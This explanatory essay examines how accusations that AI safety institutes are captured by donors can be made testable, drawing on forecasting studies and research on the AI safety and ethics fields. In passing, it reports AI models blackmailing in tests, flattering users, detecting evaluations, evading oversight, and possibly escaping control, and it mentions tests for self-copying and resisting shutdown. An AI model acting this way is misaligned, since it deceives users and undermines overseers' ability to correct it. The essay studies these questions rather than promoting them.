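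A bill can't show what Amodei was thinking or how large the risk is, and people who disagree about the risk may see the same strict clause as a necessary precaution or an unnecessary burden. But an amendment could come close to testing Anthropic's priorities. If a member of Congress proposed to exempt every developer below a certain revenue and have a public agency appoint and pay all evaluators, Anthropic and its largest competitors would face the same safety provisions, but most of the supposed moat would disappear. Sacks and Amodei could both say now whether they would support such an amendment.

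## Commitments that keep the charge testable

David Sacks set Anthropic a test in advance, but an honest company would probably have failed it too. An accuser who hopes to persuade people outside their own camp has to commit to more than a test. Six commitments, which would fit on one page, are useful, but it helps to know how people can game each of them.

### A baseline somebody else wrote

The accuser starts by taking the baseline from a document that somebody else wrote for another purpose. For a government agency, the natural choice is its statute. In an article for ProMarket, Daniel Carpenter suggests comparing an agency's decisions with what Congress intended in laws that the President signed and the courts upheld if challenged. A body without a statute may have a charter or a published method for ranking risks. With such a baseline, the accuser can't just assume that an honest institute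 would have agreed with them.

But the special interest may have shaped the statute too. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, points out that companies can win laws that suit them, and that an agency that then looks captured may only be carrying out a defective mandate. His example is the Minerals Management Service, which had to both promote offshore drilling and keep it safe. Carrigan cited the agency's mandate as a reason to doubt that the industry had captured it, but Shapiro thinks the case for capture is clear. They disagree partly because Shapiro doesn't accept the mandate as a measure of the public interest.

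Accusers can also pick a ranking that suits them, because governments, companies and international bodies rank AI risks differently and someone who reads ten rankings will probably find one they like. A ranking is more convincing if it puts the accuser's favourite risk lower than they would.

The accuser then names the captor and each step by which the captor changed the decision. Carpenter and Moss encourage researchers to be more concrete about such mechanisms. At the institute, the accuser might claim that the donor's programme officer set a condition in March, the director accepted it, and the staff rewrote their draft budget. Each step should leave its own traces. If the director's calendar shows no meeting with the officer, the accuser can't switch to an unnamed intermediary.

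An accuser can game this commitment by naming many paths. If they name five, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of seeming to fit by coincidence, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will. The accuser should identify the main path and treat the others as weaker claims.

### Finding the crux

A crux is a belief such that a person who changed it would change their conclusion. The Center for Applied Rationality, or CFAR, which teaches reasoning skills, developed a procedure called double crux for finding one that two opponents share. If they disagree about a claim A, they look for another claim, B, that they also disagree about and that could change either person's mind about A. At the institute it might go like this:

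1. The accuser and the director state their disagreement. The accuser says the donor captured the institute, and the director says the staff followed the research.
2. They make it concrete by defining their terms and choosing a specific case. They agree to discuss only the decision to move half the budget.
3. Each lists their own cruxes, and they compare the lists. The accuser would drop the charge if the staff had wanted to move half before the donor got in touch. The director would concede if the staff had wanted to move much less. So they share a crux, which is what the staff wanted before they heard from the donor.
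4. Each imagines finding out that they are wrong about it, and checks whether they really would change their mind.
5. If either would not, they go back and look for another.

CFAR counts the procedure as a success once both people accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the facts. In its example, two people agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and shouldn't otherwise. They can then look at the evidence on whether uniforms prevent bullying.

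In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien labels the technique "preliminary/tentative", and CFAR compared its earlier account to a folk recipe. An accuser can use part of the technique without a willing partner, since anyone can publish their own cruxes. But people can offer a decoy, a belief that nobody will check or that wouldn't change their mind. Their record is a partial safeguard, because it may show whether they changed their mind when an earlier crux went against them.

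Some disagreements about the budget rest on values and have no factual crux, but the two sides can still share a crux about what the donor did.

### Dates and sizes

An update condition is a crux with numbers and a deadline. The accuser says how likely the charge is to be true now, what observation would change that estimate and by how much, and when they will check.

Suppose the accuser puts the chance of capture at 60 per cent and expects the institute to release all its correspondence with the donor by 1 June. The accuser promises to go up to 90 per cent if the letters make the grant depend on the budget, and down to 30 per cent if they don't. As in the earlier calculation about the budget shift, the possible later figures must average out to the present one. So the promise implies that the accuser thinks both results equally likely:

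0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

An accuser who wanted to look open-minded at little risk might promise to go up to 90 per cent but down only to 59. If p is the chance that the letters contain a condition, then

0.9p + 0.59(1 − p) = 0.6,

which makes p about 0.03. This accuser either expects to find nothing in the letters, and has picked a test that can hardly hurt the charge, or has chosen numbers that don't fit together. Anyone can do this sum, which is a good reason to ask for both figures.

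Vague wording is harder to notice. "A sentence that makes payment depend on the share of the budget spent on loss-of-control tests" is much narrower than "signs of pressure", which could describe almost any letter from a donor. A distant date also lets an accuser repeat the charge for years before having to answer for it.

### Swapping the sides

Under the symmetry test, accusers ask whether they would still call the conduct capture if it had moved priorities towards their own. At the institute, this means comparing the original case with the mirror case. The accusers then write their answer as a rule, for example that a move towards a donor's priorities within a year of a large grant justifies an investigation. They have to apply that rule to their friends as well.

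*Reversal tests in argument and debate*, a post on LessWrong, recommends much the same check, because people tend to accept weak arguments for things they already believe. One comment on the post objects that the name belongs to a different test. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) were concerned with bias towards the status quo. If someone thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence, Bostrom and Ord would ask whether it would be good to lower it. A person who says no to both is claiming that the present level is about right. That is unlikely for a quantity that could take many values, so the person needs to give a reason. Bostrom and Ord add that people can often give one, in a passage quoted on LessWrong's page *Reversal test*.

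Bostrom and Ord's test would be useful against someone who accepted the institute's equal split but objected to moving it further in either direction. It is awkward to apply to the original budget, because an institute that already spends everything on audits can't spend more on them without a bigger budget. The symmetry test still works there, because it compares two donors while keeping the conduct the same.

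It is also the easiest commitment to fake, because anyone can say they would have objected to a similar grant to their own side. What they said about real grants to their side is better evidence. An accuser could also ask a colleague to judge a description of the case that leaves out which risk the donor cares about. Some differences between donors do matter. An accuser may treat a company that profits from lighter testing differently from a foundation, provided the rule covers every such company.

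### A judge chosen beforehand

The last commitment is to agree on who will read the documents, and what question they will answer, before anyone knows what the documents contain. In his ProMarket article, Carpenter found problems with all the obvious candidates. Courts are poorly suited to deciding when influence amounts to capture. Economists can show that a rule costs more than it is worth, but an inefficient rule isn't necessarily a captured one. Inspectors general, who investigate US agencies from within the government, have the right powers but may be too busy. Universities take money from companies and governments. Carpenter would like an accepted index of capture, but nobody has produced one.

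A narrow question makes the choice easier. An auditor who knows nothing about AI can check whether a grant agreement contains a condition, or whether a draft is older than the grant, so neither side has to accept the other's experts on AI risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly recommends that governments use the industry's expertise but have robust ways of independently checking companies' safety claims.

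People can game this by proposing a friend, or by finding fault with the judge after losing. As a precaution, each side can name a person and let those two choose a third as the judge. Both sides should also state any objections to the judge at the start, and raise later ones only if they learn something new.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Once the documents arrive, someone has to decide how much each item counts. Political scientists call this process tracing, which means examining evidence within a single case to find out what caused what. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four tests for evidence, which differ in whether passing is necessary for accepting a hypothesis, sufficient, both or neither.

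He illustrates them with a Sherlock Holmes story in which somebody has killed a racehorse trainer named Straker:

- A straw-in-the-wind test is neither necessary nor sufficient. The stable dog did nothing in the night, which suggests that it knew whoever took the horse, but there could be other reasons.
- A hoop test is necessary but not sufficient. A suspect must have had a weapon that could have killed Straker, and a suspect who had one stays on the list.
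- A smoking-gun test is sufficient but not necessary. A maid carried the drugged food to the stable from Straker's house, so the plan to drug the stable boy began there.
- A doubly decisive test is both, so it confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the rest. Single pieces of evidence rarely do this in social science, but a combination sometimes can.

In terms of likelihood ratios, failing a hoop test counts heavily against the charge because the evidence would almost certainly exist if the charge were true. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports the charge, since such evidence would hardly ever appear if it were false. Evidence often cited in charges of capture fits the scheme as follows.

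| Evidence | Usual test | If it is there | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grant from the alleged captor | Hoop | The charge survives | The claim that a grant caused the shift fails |
| A senior employee who came from the donor's foundation | Straw in the wind | The charge is slightly more likely | The charge is slightly less likely |
| A leaked instruction to change the budget, which the director followed | Smoking gun | The charge is very likely | The charge is somewhat less likely |
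| A shift that began only after the donor made contact | Hoop | The charge survives | The claim that the donor started the shift fails |

A grant doesn't prove capture, since honest institutes receive grants too, but many accusers treat it as proof. If an institute's priorities shifted before the money arrived, that often counts strongly against the charge. However, an institute may change its budget in the hope of attracting a donor, so the date of first contact is a better test for ruling out capture than the date of payment.

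Collier warns against applying the categories rigidly, since the same piece of evidence can belong to different tests depending on what the investigator already knows. If the foundation employs half the specialists in the field, hiring one of them is almost no evidence of capture. If the institute created the post at the donor's request, the hire is much more suspicious. Several straws in the wind can add up to important evidence, but only if they are reasonably independent. For example, the institute may hire someone from the foundation and be invited to its conference because of the same friendship.

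In a 2019 addendum, Collier endorses two later improvements. Sherry Zaks pointed out that rival explanations don't always exclude each other, so evidence for one isn't automatically evidence against another. Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs used Bayesian methods to replace the yes-or-no categories with degrees. Both suit the institute's case, because the research may explain part of the shift and the donor the rest.

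### The charge, written out

An accuser who accepted all six commitments might publish something like this:

> The institute ranks risks by a method it published two years before the grant. By that method, the new results justify moving 20 per cent of the testing budget to loss-of-control tests, but the institute moved 50 per cent. I put the chance at 60 per cent that it did so because the donor's programme officer made the grant depend on it and the director agreed in March. I will raise that to 90 if the auditor we have both accepted finds such a condition by 1 June, and lower it to 30 if the auditor sees all the letters and finds none. I would say the same about a donor who wanted more audits, even though I earn part of my income from audits.

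The director can reply that the method supports 50 per cent, and both sides can argue about that without mentioning the donor. The charge also leads to predictions that people can check without a leaked letter.

| | If the donor captured the institute | If the staff changed priorities honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Drafts stay near 20 per cent until the donor makes contact, then jump to 50 | Drafts approach 50 per cent as the staff study the results, whatever the donor is doing |
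| Response to new evidence | Other laboratories fail to reproduce the results, and the budget stays where it is | The institute moves money back to audits |
| Positions that cost the funder | The institute delays or plays down tests in which models obey their overseers | It publishes them promptly, even if the donor loses support for its cause |
| After the money ends | The share spent on loss-of-control tests falls back towards 20 per cent | The share stays near 50 per cent unless the evidence changes |

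Timing will be hard to interpret if the grant and the results arrived in the same month. The test of new evidence depends on luck, since the other laboratories may reproduce the results. Publication is probably the most useful row because the institute will have many chances to publish something the donor dislikes. For the last row, an institute that hopes for a second grant has reason to keep the donor happy after the first runs out, and one that has hired specialists can't change its work quickly. It would be fairer to look two years after the donor has ruled out any renewal, and to compare shares of the budget, since the total may have fallen.

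In the mirror case, the accuser would say that the new findings on discrimination justified moving 20 per cent of the budget to audits and that the other donor's grant bought the move of a further 30 per cent. If that donor captured the institute, the audit share in the drafts should jump after first contact and the budget should stay the same even if later studies find less discrimination. The institute should also be slow to publish an audit that clears a hiring tool the donor has campaigned against, and should gradually return to loss-of-control tests once the grant can't be renewed. If the staff moved on the evidence, we would expect the opposite on each point. An accuser who finds these predictions fair in one case and absurd in the other has failed the symmetry test.

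In return, the accused director should disclose who pays the institute, on what terms, and which senior staff have worked for the donor or applied for a job there. The director should also publish in advance which results would change the new budget. For example, the institute might promise to return a quarter of its budget to audits by December if fewer than one model in ten evades oversight in the next two rounds of tests. If the director won't name any such result, outsiders can't tell whether the director is following the evidence or the donor.

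### Risks that may give no warning

People who forecast a danger should also say what would change their minds. When this is unclear, others start looking for other explanations of the forecast. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves it unclear. The three had founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. They summarize the book as arguing that AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough.

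Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about earlier systems, not proof from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, and call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They say that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness shows little about its goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues think one could use the same reasoning to argue that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

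S.K. answers this well in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply, arguing that no existing model could survive without people or take over, so a model would gain nothing by trying. S.K. adds that the best models can probably detect when they are being tested. If S.K. is right, harmless behaviour today is about equally likely whether or not future systems will be dangerous, so it shouldn't reassure anyone much.

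But people who give this answer have to be consistent about bad behaviour too. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misconduct that they say fit their theory, including blackmail in tests and extreme flattery of users. If such conduct supports the theory, its absence would have counted against it, at least a little.

Barnett and colleagues' reply is also hard to test. They say all six behaviours are human, not alien, since people blackmail and flatter too. But people have done almost every bad thing one can think of, so it is hard to see what AI behaviour would count as alien. S.K. offers GPT-4o's obsession with spirals as an example, and adds that human-like motives would be little comfort, given what humans have done to each other. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 could have been a useful test, but one side can call it an early sign of AI escaping control while the other calls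 it ordinary cheating that people caught. Without figures written down beforehand, it is hard to say who should have changed their mind, or by how much.

Some readers distrusted the essay because Mechanize stands to gain from faster AI, and others answered that Yudkowsky and Soares are paid to warn about AI. Neither point helps anyone decide how dangerous AI is.

Better conditions might come from the questions on which the book's thesis depends, according to a review in Lawfare: how hard it is to align AI with human intentions, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The review says the authors perhaps can't settle these questions, but the period before superhuman AI should produce observations. A believer could say how far their estimate would fall if misconduct in tests became rarer as models improved, including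 in tests the models didn't recognize as tests, and a sceptic could say how far theirs would rise if it became more common.

Someone whose estimate wouldn't change in either case should admit that it rests on argument alone. That may be legitimate, since *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* counts prediction and analysis as evidence for policy alongside observed harms. But other people then have to judge the argument, and the forecaster can't claim that events have confirmed the estimate.

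### Who carries the burden

These commitments are demanding for accusers, many of whom have few resources. A campaigner with no budget would have to name a captor, say when the pressure was applied and estimate probabilities, while the donor and the director hold the documents. Powerful interests have exploited such demands before. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that calls for more evidence helped delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s.

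Shapiro thinks people should presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts the policies that the companies it regulates want, and leave it to the agency to show otherwise. Most regulatory statutes tell agencies to protect the public as far as is reasonable, and companies usually want less protection than that, so an agency that keeps agreeing with them should have to explain why.

This presumption is reasonable for a regulator that keeps giving AI companies what they ask for. It fits the institute badly, because one budget doesn't show a pattern, and no statute requires the institute to do as much of one kind of testing as it can.

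Accusers aren't always the weaker party either. Sacks, a former presidential adviser, wasn't when he accused METR of being too close to Anthropic. A lower standard of proof would help him as much as it helped the campaigner.

Capture can be weak or strong, and an accusation can likewise be more or less confident, which answers part of the objection. A motive and a suspicious shift justify asking to see the grant agreement. Claiming that the donor probably influenced the budget requires more evidence, and claiming that the donor captured the institute requires evidence for every step. The campaigner can already justify asking for the agreement with public information. But the request can become an insinuation, particularly if "captured" appears in the headline and "we would like to know" appears only in the last paragraph.

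Access to documents would help more. A public institute could routinely publish its grant agreements, dated budget drafts and records of meetings with donors, so that people could see them without making an accusation. The disclosure rule should specify a few documents, because an institute could overwhelm a campaigner by releasing 100,000 pages. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a similar tactic, "information capture", in which regulated companies use the volume and technical complexity of information to gain control over decisions.

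The two sides can also share the burden of proof. Once the accuser has shown a motive and a suspicious shift, the institute has to produce specified documents by a set date, and both sides agree beforehand how much a refusal will count. Suppose that captured institutes would refuse 70 per cent of the time and uncaptured ones 20 per cent. A refusal would then raise a 30 per cent chance of capture to 60 per cent, while handing over the documents would lower it to about 14 per cent, even before anyone read them. An honest institute may want to protect its staff's privacy, so the agreed judge could read the documents in confidence.

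None of this helps when capture leaves no written trace. Casper and colleagues propose addressing uncertainty about AI risks by making it the first aim of regulation to find and study those risks, and the same approach could work for capture. A legislature could require public institutes to keep records of every conversation with a donor about their budgets. It could also limit the share of a budget that any one donor may provide, which would not require accusing anybody. But the limit would turn away honest donors too, and an institute that had read the new results correctly might then be unable to afford the tests.

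## What happens when opponents state their reasons

People who accuse each other of capture rarely sit down together to work out why they disagree. Some people with opposing views on AI risk have done so, and researchers have studied the split between the safety and ethics sides through published papers. None of them set out to test a charge of capture, but their results show how people who disagree about AI behave when they have to give reasons. An accuser needs to know this before treating that behaviour as suspicious.

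### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account.

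Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in an earlier tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organizers began their search for this second group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

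The participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarize each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The groups gave these median answers:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
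| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups' estimates hardly changed. At the end, the most worried sceptic put the risk at 2 per cent and the least worried member of the concerned group put it at 2.4. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to politicians and the public taking AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics said.

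Each group could summarize the other's arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap well. The extreme definition of catastrophe doesn't either, because the groups stayed far apart on whether AI would kill most people. They agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century but disagreed about what would happen next. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

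Participants and organizers proposed about 250 possible cruxes that could be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if a group found this, and the concerned group would worry less if years passed without such a finding. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 per cent.

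They give two examples of how much a good question could be worth. In one, a concerned person at 25 per cent thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a reassuring result, which would lower their estimate to 6.2 per cent. Its absence would raise the estimate to 29.7 per cent. In the other, a sceptic at 1 per cent thinks there is a one-in-five chance of an alarming result, which would more than triple their estimate, but only to about 3.4 per cent. Both people are open to evidence, but their estimates would still be far apart after most results.

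The concerned group and the sceptics would also learn most from different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were mainly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. News that settled one group's doubts would often leave the other group's views unchanged.

Honest opponents may still disagree after long discussion. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with an intellectual opponent whether either of them had changed their beliefs. About 34 per cent reported some change, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated". If academics with no obvious paymaster often keep their views after months of joint work, the fact that the institute's staff keep theirs after arguing with an accuser does not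 suggest that a donor controls them.

How the organizers found their participants is more relevant to capture. Open Philanthropy has long treated AI as a major risk, and its staff suggested people to speak for the concerned side. Those people may all have been sincere, but a funder can influence a debate without changing anyone's mind, by helping to choose who takes part. This is a minor problem for a study of why people disagree, since the organizers wanted two groups that were far apart, but it would be a serious one if somebody quoted the 20 per cent as what experts believe.

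Another result could support either explanation. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because a trusted peer's change of mind suggests new information has emerged, but they accept that people may also defer to their peers. If so, an interest that won over a few respected researchers could influence many others who had no contact with it.

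### What has changed since

The sceptics had made their earlier forecasts in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. The median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster about 2 per cent. Catastrophe here meant a milder outcome than extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

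In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute compared the forecasts with the outcomes of some short-term questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent and the experts 24.6 per cent.

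Over all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered energy, climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. That weakens a conclusion someone on the safety side might draw, that the sceptics had refused to see what was coming. People who forecast well were also no more or less worried about existential risk than people who forecast badly. The questions covered only about three years, so they provide little evidence about who is right about 2100. But the results make it hard to argue that either side's view of the danger comes from being bad at reading evidence in general.

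The institute now regularly surveys a larger panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Many of these experts could have moved some way towards a colleague's forecast without leaving the range they already thought plausible, whereas accusers tend to describe two camps with settled opinions.

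The panel's views have also changed. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute compared answers from summer 2025 with answers from April and May 2026. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups fell by about half in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. The superforecasters' median date for AI that outperforms most top professionals at non-physical work was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050.

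Events may have changed minds where months of argument did not. The sceptics of 2023 had said that demonstrations would move them more than theory, and the superforecasters on the later panel behaved as if this were true of them too. People who change their views in response to events are less likely to be defending a fixed position for someone else's benefit. The evidence is limited, though, because a person can expect AI to matter as much as electricity and still think it won't kill anyone.

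### Two forecasts and a joint statement

In April 2025, two groups published opposite accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, predicted that AI would transform the world within a decade and that progress would accelerate rapidly once AI automated AI research. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicted gradual, year-on-year change, as with earlier inventions. That November, the two groups wrote a joint statement for Asterisk magazine, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

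They had more in common than their forecasts suggest. According to an AI-generated abstract of the statement, they agreed that nobody has solved alignment, so developers can't make AI safe through training alone. They wanted to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own and from improving itself unmonitored. They also supported transparency from developers, independent audits, and governments that can keep track of the technology.

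Some of these measures would cost AI companies money, which is weak evidence that neither group speaks for the industry. It is weak because Amodei proposed outside evaluators for Anthropic and its rivals ten months later.

The main disagreement remains. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calls it "paradigmatic" in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, producing models so capable that present arguments about what AI can't do will no longer apply. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's effects depend more on how quickly people and organizations adopt it. According to a summary of their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they find middle ground difficult because the two sides make different causal assumptions about technology and society.

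As in the 2023 project, the two sides look for different evidence. Kokotajlo's group forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group reported that Kokotajlo's median date for this had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and it promised to update in both directions. If companies passed that point and progress didn't speed up, that would be strong evidence against his theory. For Narayanan and Kapoor, a company's own use of AI is weaker evidence than adoption in hospitals, banks and government offices. Rapid and dependable adoption there would count heavily against their view, while another benchmark record would not. An accuser may suspect bad faith if they dismiss such a record, even though they explained in advance why they would.

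Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) sort the premises in arguments about AI risk into four kinds: definitional, factual, causal and moral. At the institute, the staff and the accuser could disagree about what counts as evading oversight (definitional), how often models did it in tests (factual), whether a model that does it in a test would also do it in use (causal), or how much weight to give people AI is harming now relative to people it may harm later (moral). The participants in the 2023 project disagreed mainly about causal premises, and so do the two groups that signed the joint statement.

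This sorting makes a charge of capture more precise, because the accuser has to say which premise the donor's money changed. A factual premise is usually the easiest to check. Honest disagreement over a causal premise about systems that don't exist yet can last for years because little evidence bears on it, and the lack of evidence also makes wishful thinking easier. Dates help here, as they do with draft budgets, because the grant can't have caused a belief the staff already held.

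### Who writes with whom

In disputes over priorities, the safety side and the ethics side accuse each other of capture more often than superforecasters and safety researchers do. The evidence on these two sides comes mostly from their papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller, covers 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified each paper by counting words from a list of safety terms and a list of ethics terms. About 45 per cent of the papers used only safety terms, 46 per cent only ethics terms, and the rest both.

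Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. They measure it as the share of co-authorship links that join two people from the same camp. They report 83.1 per cent overall, with separate figures of 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers.

If one counts only links within and between the two camps, the overall figure is higher than both of the others because each link between camps counts against both separate figures but only once in the total. For every 100 links between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, the separate figures imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1 per cent, are within a camp. The separation is real, since roughly half the links would have stayed within a camp if the same people had chosen partners regardless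 of camp.

However, the calculation seems to leave out a large group. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used terms from both lists. Roytburg and Miller must either have dropped these authors or assigned each of them to a camp, since the figures fit together without a third category. A single term is enough to make an author "mixed", so not all of them work on both sets of problems. Still, the finding that "over 80% of collaborations" stay within a camp depends on ignoring or reassigning about half of the authors with at least two papers.

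Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the camps depends on a few individuals. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers with ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors accounted for 58 per cent of these chains. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of this dependence therefore reflects how these researchers collaborate in general rather than the divide between the camps. Only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels, which is better evidence of separation.

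Two fields can develop different priorities because their members learn from different people, without anyone having paid for those priorities. A doctoral student whose supervisor, reviewers and friends all study discrimination will read the strongest evidence about discrimination and hear about loss of control second-hand, and the opposite will happen to a student in a safety group. O'Connor and Weatherall's simulated communities polarized even though every agent was honest.

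The same separation could help a special interest. A donor who funded a few well-connected researchers might shift a whole field's outlook, and most of its members would see only that respected colleagues had become interested in a new topic. Nobody outside the field would be close enough to object. To tell this apart from ordinary persuasion, an investigator would need to add grant records to the network and check whether new topics spread sooner from funded researchers than from equally prominent unfunded ones.

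### Silence and overlap

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what the two fields write about each other. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, partly from their earlier review and partly from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, scored how directly each paper engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The scores put each paper into one of four groups:

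| Group | Papers | What the papers do |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 95.4% of the total | Neither engage with the other field nor combine its concerns with their own |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | 72 | Combine concerns from both fields without debating the other field's positions |
| Critical bridging | 59 | Debate the other field's positions and build on both |
| Radical confrontation | 32 | Debate the other field's positions and reject its framing |

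Attacks on the other field's framing appear in fewer than one paper in a hundred, which may surprise readers who know the dispute from social media. They are more common in ethics papers (1.48 per cent) than in safety papers (0.34 per cent).

But the label "disengagement" is unfair to many of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, while the scores measure only whether a paper discusses the other field's concerns. Someone who writes about a robot's response to noisy sensor data has no particular reason to discuss discrimination in hiring. An accuser who took the 95 per cent as proof that the fields are suppressing each other's concerns would be assuming a motive that the scores don't show. The scoring is also uncertain. When the researchers checked 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest at first and became substantial only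 after they had read its explanations and revised some of their own scores.

The fields share more problems than their separation suggests. Researchers in both worry about systems that nobody can explain, benchmarks that don't measure what they're meant to, malicious use, and weak governance. Both groups also study how to make AI follow human values, although ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose values those are. The study used a second model to record the stance towards each risk or remedy in papers that engaged with the other field or combined the two fields' concerns. These papers endorsed 71 per cent of the risks and remedies, accepted 26 per cent with conditions, and contested only about 1 per cent.

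Among the bridging papers, 13 of the 38 from the safety side, but only 1 of the 21 from the ethics side, discussed public oversight backed by real knowledge and authority, including audits whose standards the audited companies don't control. This bears on the distraction claim, because safety research that existed to protect companies from regulation would be unlikely to raise the subject. But these 38 papers are about 2 per cent of the safety collection and were written by people who had chosen to engage with the other field, so they may not be typical.

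Having problems in common doesn't settle how to divide a budget. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think some disagreements reflect legitimate differences in values that a healthy field should preserve.

### No test of capture itself

None of these studies tested a charge of capture. The forecasting projects collected people's estimates of how likely various outcomes were, the joint statement set out what its signatories believed, and the studies of papers counted words, co-authors and references. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh explicitly leave out private funding, lobbying and geopolitical interests, and say that these may be the main causes of radical confrontation. Kasirzadeh discloses an affiliation with Google DeepMind and a grant from Schmidt Sciences.

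People who honestly disagree can be expected to give clear reasons and stick to them, as the participants in 2023 did, but captured people are nearly as likely to do so. A donor who wants influence will look for articulate people who already agree, and people whose careers depend on a conclusion have plenty of time to become good at defending it. Suppose 90 per cent of uncaptured staff and 80 per cent of captured staff would give stable, well-argued reasons for the institute's new budget. Hearing such reasons would then lower the probability of capture only slightly, from 30 per cent to about 28 per cent.

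The people who took part may also be unusual. The Forecasting Research Institute chose participants partly because they seemed collaborative, and the signatories of the joint statement volunteered to look for common ground. Those who make the angriest accusations would probably not have joined, or would have behaved worse, so there is less reason to hope that such meetings would calm the wider dispute. But if cooperative people with moderators and dozens of hours hardly changed their minds, an accuser can't infer much from the stubbornness of busy opponents on social media.

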